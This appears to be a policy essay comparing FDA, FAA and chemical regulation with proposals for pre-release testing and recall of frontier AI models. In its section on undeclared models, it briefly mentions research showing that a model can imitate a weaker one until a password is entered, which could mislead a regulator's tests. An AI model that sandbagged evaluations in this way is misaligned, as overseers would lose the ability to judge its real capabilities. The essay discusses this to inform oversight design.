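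The EPA can restrict a chemical already on the market, but it usually has to complete a risk evaluation and write a regulation first. It can also fine companies that break TSCA, currently up to nearly $50,000 a day for each violation. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over PFOA, a persistent chemical used to make Teflon. The EPA alleged that DuPont had withheld evidence of risk for more than twenty years, including a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It was a record settlement for the EPA at the time, but it equaled less than six hours of DuPont's sales that year.

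These cases suggest giving an AI regulator a power like the FAA's to issue directives. The regulator could order a developer to disable one tool or repair one safeguard by a set date, and suspend the whole model only if that was not enough. If its only remedy were a complete ban, it might hesitate to act against a product that thousands of businesses relied on.

### Studies promised at approval

Regulators often approve a product on condition that the company studies it further, but the company has much less reason to hurry once it is selling the product. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Carpenter and Ezell report that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments (31%) and had submitted another eight studies for review.

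The FDA's own figures for binding requirements were somewhat better. Of 128 it set in fiscal 2008, companies had fulfilled 57 by September 2014, according to RAPS's *FDA report offers complicated picture of industry*. The agency had dropped 28 others as unnecessary or for other reasons, and 43 of the remaining 100 were still unfulfilled.

More recent evidence is much more favourable. *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes research on drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, for which companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials. Safety trials were less likely than efficacy trials to have published results. These figures may not be comparable with the older ones, because the newer research covered only safety and efficacy trials for 59 drugs. Companies may have become more diligent, but the 2008 record is still a warning to drafters who plan to let companies release a model first and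 collect the evidence later.

### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval is the clearest example of that bargain. The FDA created it in 1992, under pressure from patients, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

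The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Of those, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

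HCPLive reports that 93% of confirmatory trials for non-cancer drugs were late, compared with 46% for cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials of the most beneficial cancer drugs tended to finish soonest, so delay is a warning sign that a drug may be less beneficial.

The surrogate endpoints often turn out to be right. Of 167 cancer uses that received accelerated approval by 2022, 102 had won full approval by August 2024, according to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31, and the other 34 were unresolved. Patients got early access to many useful drugs, but nearly a quarter of the resolved cases ended in withdrawal, typically after almost four years on the market.

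### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier. The FDA accepted the later births as a sign that the babies would probably be healthier, and required a larger trial to check.

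That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and found almost no difference. Of those on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had serious complications. Removing the drug took another four years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
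| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out the arguments over the drug Makena. Covis, which then owned the drug, said the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. The FDA's drug centre replied that the drug had not worked in any of the subgroups chosen in advance. Covis then presented new analyses, including one suggesting that women with a more severe history benefited more. The centre applied the same analysis to the first trial and did not find this pattern.

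The outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the new trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena was effective. But it was the only approved drug for the purpose, and Fortune (2023) reports that Covis repeatedly tried to keep selling it while running more studies. The final decision also removed eight generic versions, according to FDA (2023).

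Thirty months passed between the proposal to withdraw Makena and the final decision. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, an AI developer would release twelve new versions in that time, so a similar dispute over an AI model could continue after the model had been replaced.

### The 2022 reforms

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, says the agency generally intends to require this. To count as under way, the trial must have a realistic completion date, enough progress to suggest the company will meet it, and at least some participants enrolled. For some drugs, the agency may want every participant enrolled before approval, because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo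 once they can get the drug from a doctor. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

Companies must now report progress on their confirmatory trials about every 180 days. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and other milestones, and can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure if the company does not pursue the trial diligently (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025).

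An AI law could go further by making provisional permission expire. Suppose a regulator allows a limited release while researchers test whether the model helps novices with laboratory work. If the permission lapsed after 120 days without satisfactory results, the developer would have to finish the study to keep selling. The regulator would not need to win a case like Makena's to stop sales. It should be able to grant a short extension if the delay was not the developer's fault.

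### Recalling a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone almost at once, a more complete withdrawal than any drug recall has achieved. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply.

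The episode is a poor model for a statute in other respects. The department used export controls, although Congress had not explicitly authorised such control over releases, according to an analysis by the Center for American Progress. Ten days earlier, an executive order had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The suspension also cut off American customers whom the department's order did not cover. A recall power should come from Congress, require the regulator to give reasons, and allow it to restrict particular functions or groups of users.

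A developer ordered to suspend a hosted model still has the weights and can go on using the model internally, unless the order covers that too. A suspension is easy to reverse, so a regulator could reasonably impose a short one on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban.

*The open weight paradox* points out that published weights are beyond this kind of control, and even weights released to a limited group can escape it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta got some copies taken down but could not stop them from spreading.

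After a dangerous open model is released, a regulator could still make large hosting companies remove it. Removal would reduce casual use but do little to stop determined attackers who already had copies. Penalties for publishing weights without permission would therefore have to deter the developer before release.

### Finding undeclared models

Regulators can only block or recall models that they know about. The size of a large training run makes it hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would need

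10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips would draw some 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, which is enough for roughly 34,000 American homes. Both the electricity supplier and the data centre's owner might notice that. *Certified Safe* therefore considers undeclared training one of the easier enforcement problems. It proposes audits of large data centres and identity checks on cloud customers, to stop anyone splitting a training run between providers.

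But that judgement relied partly on a duty to report large computing clusters under Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Efficient training is also harder to detect. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 used about a thirtieth as much computing, so under the same assumptions it would need fewer than 1,000 chips. A developer that already operates a one-gigawatt data centre could run the 40-megawatt job using 4% of its power. Electricity use would therefore be more likely to expose a new company than a secret project at an established one, where inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips.

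Undeclared use is harder to detect than undeclared training. A developer could copy a model after a supervised training run and let its engineers use it before approval. From outside, this would look like any other computing. The developer could also get one model approved and sell another. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password, so even testing the model that is actually sold could mislead the regulator. *Certified Safe* describes unapproved use as one of the most serious obstacles to its proposal.

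Employees may be the best source of evidence. In the Volkswagen emissions case, an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial misconduct, paid them more than $500 million in 2021 alone. An AI law could offer similar rewards and forbid retaliation. The reports would also make fines more effective. If a developer expected to gain $1 billion from secret use and saw a 20% chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed

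$1 billion ÷ 0.2 = $5 billion

to make cheating unprofitable. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 80%, $1.25 billion would be enough.

Foreign AI models would be harder to keep out than foreign drugs. The FDA can have unapproved drugs stopped at the border, and a US regulator could similarly bar American companies from hosting a foreign model, but it could not keep out weights that anyone can download. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. They worry that countries with looser rules could attract laboratories, but point out that drug standards in Europe instead became stricter and closer to American ones.

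### Blocking a release as a prior restraint

In the United States, blocking a model's release could also be unconstitutional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares drug-style approval of AI models to a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers continue publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

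Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases the objection on two rights. The first is Americans' right to receive information from any source, including a machine. The second is developers' right to editorial control, which they exercise when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. The Supreme Court recognised a similar right in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned how social media companies select and arrange users' posts. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also builds on *Moody*. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

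*Moody* may not extend that far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the result might differ if a company left decisions about content to an AI. Developers often cannot predict what their models will write, which also makes it harder to treat each output as the developer's own message.

The argument is weaker still for weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. A federal appeals court drew a related distinction in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code could be speech but held that the ban targeted what the program did.

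By the same reasoning, a law that blocked models for what they can do, such as breaking into computers, would be easier to defend than one that blocked them for the opinions they express. Biological advice is a harder case because the danger lies in the words themselves. The government would have a very strong interest in preventing a pandemic, but it would need evidence that the model made one more likely. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that models could be regulated even if they had some First Amendment protection.

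The outcome of the case could also depend on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it lacked safeguards against censorship. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and prove there that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Courts have been more lenient with permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in a public park.

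If *Freedman* applied to AI, courts would probably strike down a rule that kept a model off the market whenever the regulator missed its deadline. A drafter could prepare for this by requiring the regulator to approve a model or go to court within a fixed time. The developer would still have to submit test results, but the regulator would have to prove to a judge that the model was dangerous. This would give weaker protection than blocking release by default, especially if the regulator had too few staff to bring cases on time.

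A rule that only required developers to publish their test results would avoid a prior restraint, but it could be challenged as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. LawAI reports that the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI, which is challenging the law, would eventually win.

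## Counting the cost of delay against the harm prevented

An enforceable testing law makes good products wait along with bad ones. The regulator can err by clearing a harmful product or by holding back a good one. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Delay is a milder form of the second error, because people lose the product's benefits only until it is cleared.

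### Why officials fear one error more

Drug regulators have usually taken more blame for harmful approvals than for delays. A bad drug leaves victims whose families can testify before Congress, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it could have saved them. *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (Seidman, 1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who said that congressional hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count over the previous ten years. The agency could not find one hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

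Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new heart drugs, because one official who distrusted drug companies was able to block them. When managers later moved some sceptical reviewers to other jobs, congressional committees investigated the managers.

Political pressure can also favour approval. In 1988 more than a thousand people protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments. An AI regulator might face more of this pressure than the FDA did in the 1970s, since the developer of a delayed model would know what the delay was costing and could afford to lobby against it.

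### Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to put a price on both errors, delaying good drugs and allowing bad ones. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first four years as they learned that it didn't work. He found little difference in demand over that period and concluded that the requirement prevented little waste.

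The number of drugs based on new compounds fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between innovation and growth in demand to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Seidman summarises Peltzman's results roughly as follows.

| Effect on consumers | Annual value |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of $100 million |
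| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition | Loss of $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

Critics, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), disputed Peltzman's analysis. The decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments took effect, and there was a similar decline in other countries. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman replied that the agency's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

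Peltzman's measure of waste is the weakest part of his study. Steady sales may mean that a drug works, or only that doctors haven't discovered that it doesn't. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found that nearly a third of those it evaluated were ineffective. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated the benefit of the amendments. His findings on innovation have more support. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, cites Steven Wiggins's estimate, based only on data from the 1970s, that regulation had cut the rate of new drug introductions by 60%.

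### Deaths from late approval of beta blockers

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that Americans had lost more from waiting for useful drugs than they had gained in safety. An FDA official told senators in 1973 that Americans could get treatment as good as any in the world, but another official modified that claim in 1974.

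Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became the best-known example. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, a use it estimated could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial behind the decision had appeared seven months earlier, so Gieringer estimated that the wait led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Wardell had pointed to evidence for beta blockers from 1974. Counting from that year, Gieringer estimated 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

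The larger figure assumes that doctors would have prescribed the drugs widely as soon as the first evidence appeared. Gieringer also notes that American doctors could already prescribe another beta blocker, propranolol, for this purpose, though they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The seven-month estimate is more credible because the trial had by then shown a benefit.

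Another beta blocker shows the opposite risk. When senators challenged Peltzman in 1973 to name useful drugs that Americans lacked, he mentioned practolol, which was on sale in Britain. The drug turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 British casualties.

Gieringer also estimated how many deaths delay would cause across all drugs. He judged from death rates and experts' opinions that new drugs had reduced annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. That is an improvement of about 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. In a population of roughly 200 million, delaying each year's improvement by a year would cause 3,700 to 7,600 additional deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade.

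For comparison, he estimated that thalidomide could have caused 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States if the FDA had approved it. But his calculation assumes that a delay in approval postpones every later benefit by the same amount. It also leaves out the people saved because companies abandoned dangerous drugs they expected the FDA to refuse. These people are as hard to identify as those who died waiting for good drugs.

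### Faster reviews and the cost of Vioxx

FDA reviews became faster after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees. By one estimate, earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by 2005, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

That estimate relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to send to the FDA, and attributed only about 1,350 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead used the medical records of patients in California. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal and each death cost 16.2 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of

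88,000 × 0.44 × 16.2 ≈ 627,000 years,

about twice the highest estimate of what faster review had gained. Another FDA official objected that Graham's deaths came from a mathematical model. A slower review might also have approved Vioxx, since clear evidence of the danger came from trials that finished after it went on sale. Still, one mistake with a very popular drug can outweigh the benefit of years of faster approvals.

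Officials may also rush without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved nearly 19% of their drugs in December. These drugs had more reported side effects than others. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner.

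Regulators can sometimes decide quickly without accepting weaker evidence. Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people, and in December 2020 the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks after the company applied. Manufacturers had prepared for production before they knew the results. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) judges the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval unprecedented, because it helped the economy as well as people's health.

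Mulligan also warns that people may turn to unregulated treatments while they wait for approved ones. Likewise, someone waiting for a new AI model might download a foreign one and remove its safeguards.

### Setting the standard by the severity of the disease

A regulator can vary the standard of proof according to how much harm each type of error would cause. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used data on death and disability to quantify the harm from approving an ineffective drug with side effects and from rejecting an effective one. For each disease, they calculated the trial size and significance threshold that would minimise the expected harm. A higher threshold lets more ineffective drugs pass.

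| Disease | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The usual threshold is 2.5% for every disease, which by this calculation is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Someone who is dying and has no other treatment loses relatively little by trying a drug that fails.

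Such a loose standard would also make it harder to learn which drugs work. If 1,000 pancreatic cancer drugs entered trials and 100 were effective, about 250 ineffective ones would pass. Doctors would have to choose among drugs that mostly didn't work, and the companies selling them would have little reason to find out which ones worked.

Gieringer would go further and let patients take any drug after adequate warnings. That is a serious alternative when the person who accepts the risk also bears it. It is much weaker for an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the victims would not have chosen to use the model. The standard of proof for frontier models should therefore depend mainly on how much harm they could do to other people.

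### How long aircraft certification takes

According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years, and certifying a modified one typically takes three to five. These periods include design work and tests that a careful manufacturer would do anyway, so they overstate the delay regulation causes.

Certification of new 737 MAX models slowed sharply after the two crashes. The first model was certified in March 2017, about 13 months after its first flight. The longest model, the 737-10, first flew in June 2021 and was certified more than five years later, in October 2026, a few months after the smaller 737-7 (Boeing, 2026). *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) reports that deliveries should begin in 2027. Part of the delay came from a fault in the engine anti-icing system, which could overheat and damage the engine's housing.

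Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. In October 2025 it postponed that delivery to 2027 and recorded a $4.9 billion charge. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has since announced further delays, which *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributes to the engine's pending approval. On 27 October 2026 Boeing still lacked the FAA's permission to complete its certification flight tests, according to Eastmoney's *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证* (2026). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) forecasts another delay.

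Tests had found serious problems with the aircraft. In 2019 the fuselage tore during a strength test, just short of the required load. In 2024 Boeing suspended test flights after finding cracks in parts that transfer the engines' thrust to the aircraft. A quicker process might have left airlines to discover some of these faults.

Airlines can keep flying older 777s while they wait for the new version, so they mainly lose money and burn more fuel. Similarly, people waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one, so they miss only the improvement. That improvement could be large if the new model can do something valuable that the old one can't.

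### Whether chemical reviews favour older substances

There is much less evidence about the cost of delaying new chemicals. Manufacturers argue that TSCA keeps older and more harmful substances in use by treating existing chemicals more leniently than new ones.

GAO reported in 2005 that about 700 new chemicals entered commerce each year. From 2017 to 2022, the EPA completed only about 194 reviews a year. These figures count different things, and demand for new chemicals may have changed, so they do not measure the effect of the 2016 amendments. But delay does give companies an incentive to keep using existing chemicals, because a factory can go on using an old solvent while it waits six months or more for permission to try a replacement.

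A new chemical may not be safer than the one it replaces. DuPont developed GenX to replace PFOA in making Teflon, and the EPA allowed production under an order in 2009. In 2017 people in North Carolina learned that GenX was in their drinking water. The EPA would need to review and compare a new chemical and the one it would replace to know whether a delay was protecting anyone.

A testing law could also keep worse AI models in use. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew fewer than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Delaying Astra would have left people using Sol for longer. But Astra is much better at breaking into computer networks, so its release brought a greater risk of misuse.

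### The case against an FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the beta-blocker deaths to argue that excessive caution can kill. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the short lives of AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months". But the drug figure covers the whole process from discovery to registration, including years of research and trials. A 30-day review would take up about 7 to 10% of such a model's life, or less if it overlapped with the developer's own testing.

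The objection is stronger if developers cannot use a model during its review to build the next one. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one release every 75 days, a 30-day pause would lengthen each cycle to 105 days and slow progress by more than a quarter. If the wait applied only to public release, customers would get each model 30 days later, but development need not slow.

Critics also point out that delaying a model holds up many uses at once, from reading medical scans to detecting fraud. The regulator can limit the delay by testing for a few serious harms instead of judging every use. It should also leave out the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Peltzman's study criticized. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* observes that makers of general-purpose AI are less likely to make specific, easily tested claims. For urgent uses such as fixing software flaws, the regulator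 could allow early access, which the critics consider reasonable for cybersecurity defenders.

The objection that pre-market review would reduce competition has good support. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* warns of technological stagnation, and large firms can more easily pay for compliance staff and withstand delays. Mulligan found that when regulatory barriers to generic drugs fell after 2017, more companies entered the market and prices dropped. If reviewing an AI model cost $3.3 million, it would add 0.3% to the costs of a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, but 11% to the costs of one that had spent $30 million. Fees based on revenue would reduce this disadvantage, but they would not help a small company that could not sell its only product during the review.

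Testing can also make a market work better. Seidman describes how, without regulation, doctors depended on drug companies for information they could not easily check. Companies made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America than in the United States, where the FDA set standards for promotion. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's requirements expanded public understanding of drugs by making companies pay for research and documentation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's experience to propose oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on.

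Even Gieringer accepts that a delay may increase confidence in a drug and help it reach more patients once it is on sale. A small AI developer could benefit in the same way, because a hospital that had never heard of the company could look at independent test results. Mandatory testing and publication of the results could provide much of this information even if regulators had no power to block release. But a developer that could release its model whatever the results would have less reason to run the most demanding tests.

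### A 30-day delay in numbers

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *b* be the daily benefit of having the new model instead of the old one, *p* the chance that releasing it without review leads to a catastrophe, *r* the chance that the review would prevent that catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it happened. Ignoring the cost of the tests, a 30-day delay is worthwhile if

p × r × L > 30 × b.

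Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would be worth an extra $100 million a day, so a 30-day delay costs $3 billion, and that the review has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The table shows the expected loss that the review would prevent.

| Chance of catastrophe without review | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
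| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The review is worth the delay in only three of the nine cases. To justify the delay, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 167 for a $1 trillion catastrophe, or 1 in 1,667 for a $10 trillion one. Nobody can reliably distinguish between those probabilities for a new model, so two reasonable people could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

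Either side can also choose assumptions that settle the argument in advance. A supporter of testing can take the catastrophe to be human extinction and assign it a loss large enough to justify almost any delay. A critic can suppose that the model would bring forward a treatment as valuable as timolol, saving 10,000 lives a year. A 30-day delay would mean about 820 more deaths. At $10 million a life, that would add $8.2 billion to the cost of waiting, and the delay would be justified only if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe were more than 1 in 45.

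The regulator has more control over the length of the delay and the quality of the review. If most tests ran before the model was ready for release, the added wait might fall to ten days and cost $1 billion under the original assumptions. If better tests also raised the chance of preventing a catastrophe to 80%, the review would be worthwhile for a $1 trillion catastrophe with a probability above

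$1 billion ÷ (0.8 × $1 trillion) = 1 in 800.

A regulator could more easily justify a longer wait before a developer published a model's weights, because it could later end an unnecessary delay but could not undo a release it had approved too soon.

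## Judging current AI proposals by what the precedents show

No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a frontier model, and the main AI safety bill in Congress wouldn't either. Most current schemes require developers to disclose their tests, submit to outside review, or both. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the government has to act to stop it.

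### What is in force and what is proposed

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it.

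Three states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) had not taken effect by July. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

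The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, try to defeat their safeguards, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance in another way.

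In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte describes as part of the same framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

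Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the FAA in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. After safety advocates attacked the bill, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

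The table puts the same questions to the main schemes.

| Question | Order 14409 | State laws | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and stage | Models with advanced cyber abilities, before release to partners | Models above 10^26 operations, mainly at release | Models with systemic risk, from development onwards | Models above 10^26 operations at release, and internal use at larger developers | Frontier models, at release or in use |
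| Burden of proof | None | Developer describes its own assessment | Developer assesses and reduces risk | Developer reports; government must justify a suspension | Government must persuade a court |
| If the regulator does nothing | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Test standard | Classified cyber benchmark | Developer's own framework | State-of-the-art evaluations | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | None set by the government |
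| Tester | Government, by agreement | Developer; Illinois adds an auditor | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Developer; licensed evaluators at the largest firms | Registered evaluators who certify themselves |
| Re-testing | Not specified | New report after a substantial modification | Updates after major changes, and every six months for the strongest models | New report after a substantial modification; review at least every six months | Periodic evaluation |
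| Updating | NSA director sets the threshold | Mainly new legislation | Revised code and Commission rules | Regulations reviewed every year | New act of Congress |
| Sanction | None | Fines | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | Fines and temporary suspension | Court order blocking the model |

### Release without a waiting period

Executive Order 14409 copies the 30-day wait before a drug's first human trial, but not the FDA's power to impose a clinical hold. A developer can decline to take part, and the order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds. The framework may answer some of these questions, but it is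 unpublished, so the public and companies outside the programme can't check.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with," deploying it, so the developer could publish its test results and release the model on the same day. California's rule works the same way. Both are weaker on this point than the original TSCA of 1976, the weakest of the three American precedents, which gave the EPA 90 days to review a new chemical. A report published at release can help customers and researchers, but it gives officials no time to act on a bad result before the model is released.

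The European code most resembles REACH, the EU's chemicals law. A company that signs the code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though some of the detail can follow up to 15 working days later. The company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't need the AI Office to agree. The Commission can later demand changes or have the model withdrawn. Like the EU's chemicals agency, the AI Office could have trouble catching poor evidence. But it has far fewer files to read, so it could examine every one closely if it had the staff.

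The EU's penalties are much heavier than California's. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. But California's law mainly requires a company to publish its safety practices and follow them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that xAI complies by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices only in general terms. A larger fine wouldn't make that framework more detailed, because xAI is not breaking the law.

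### Proving danger before stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This resembles the FAA's power to issue airworthiness directives. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and could cover one use, one group of customers or a model without a particular safeguard. It could also cover internal use, and by default would extend to altered versions of the same weights. The developer could challenge the order at a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

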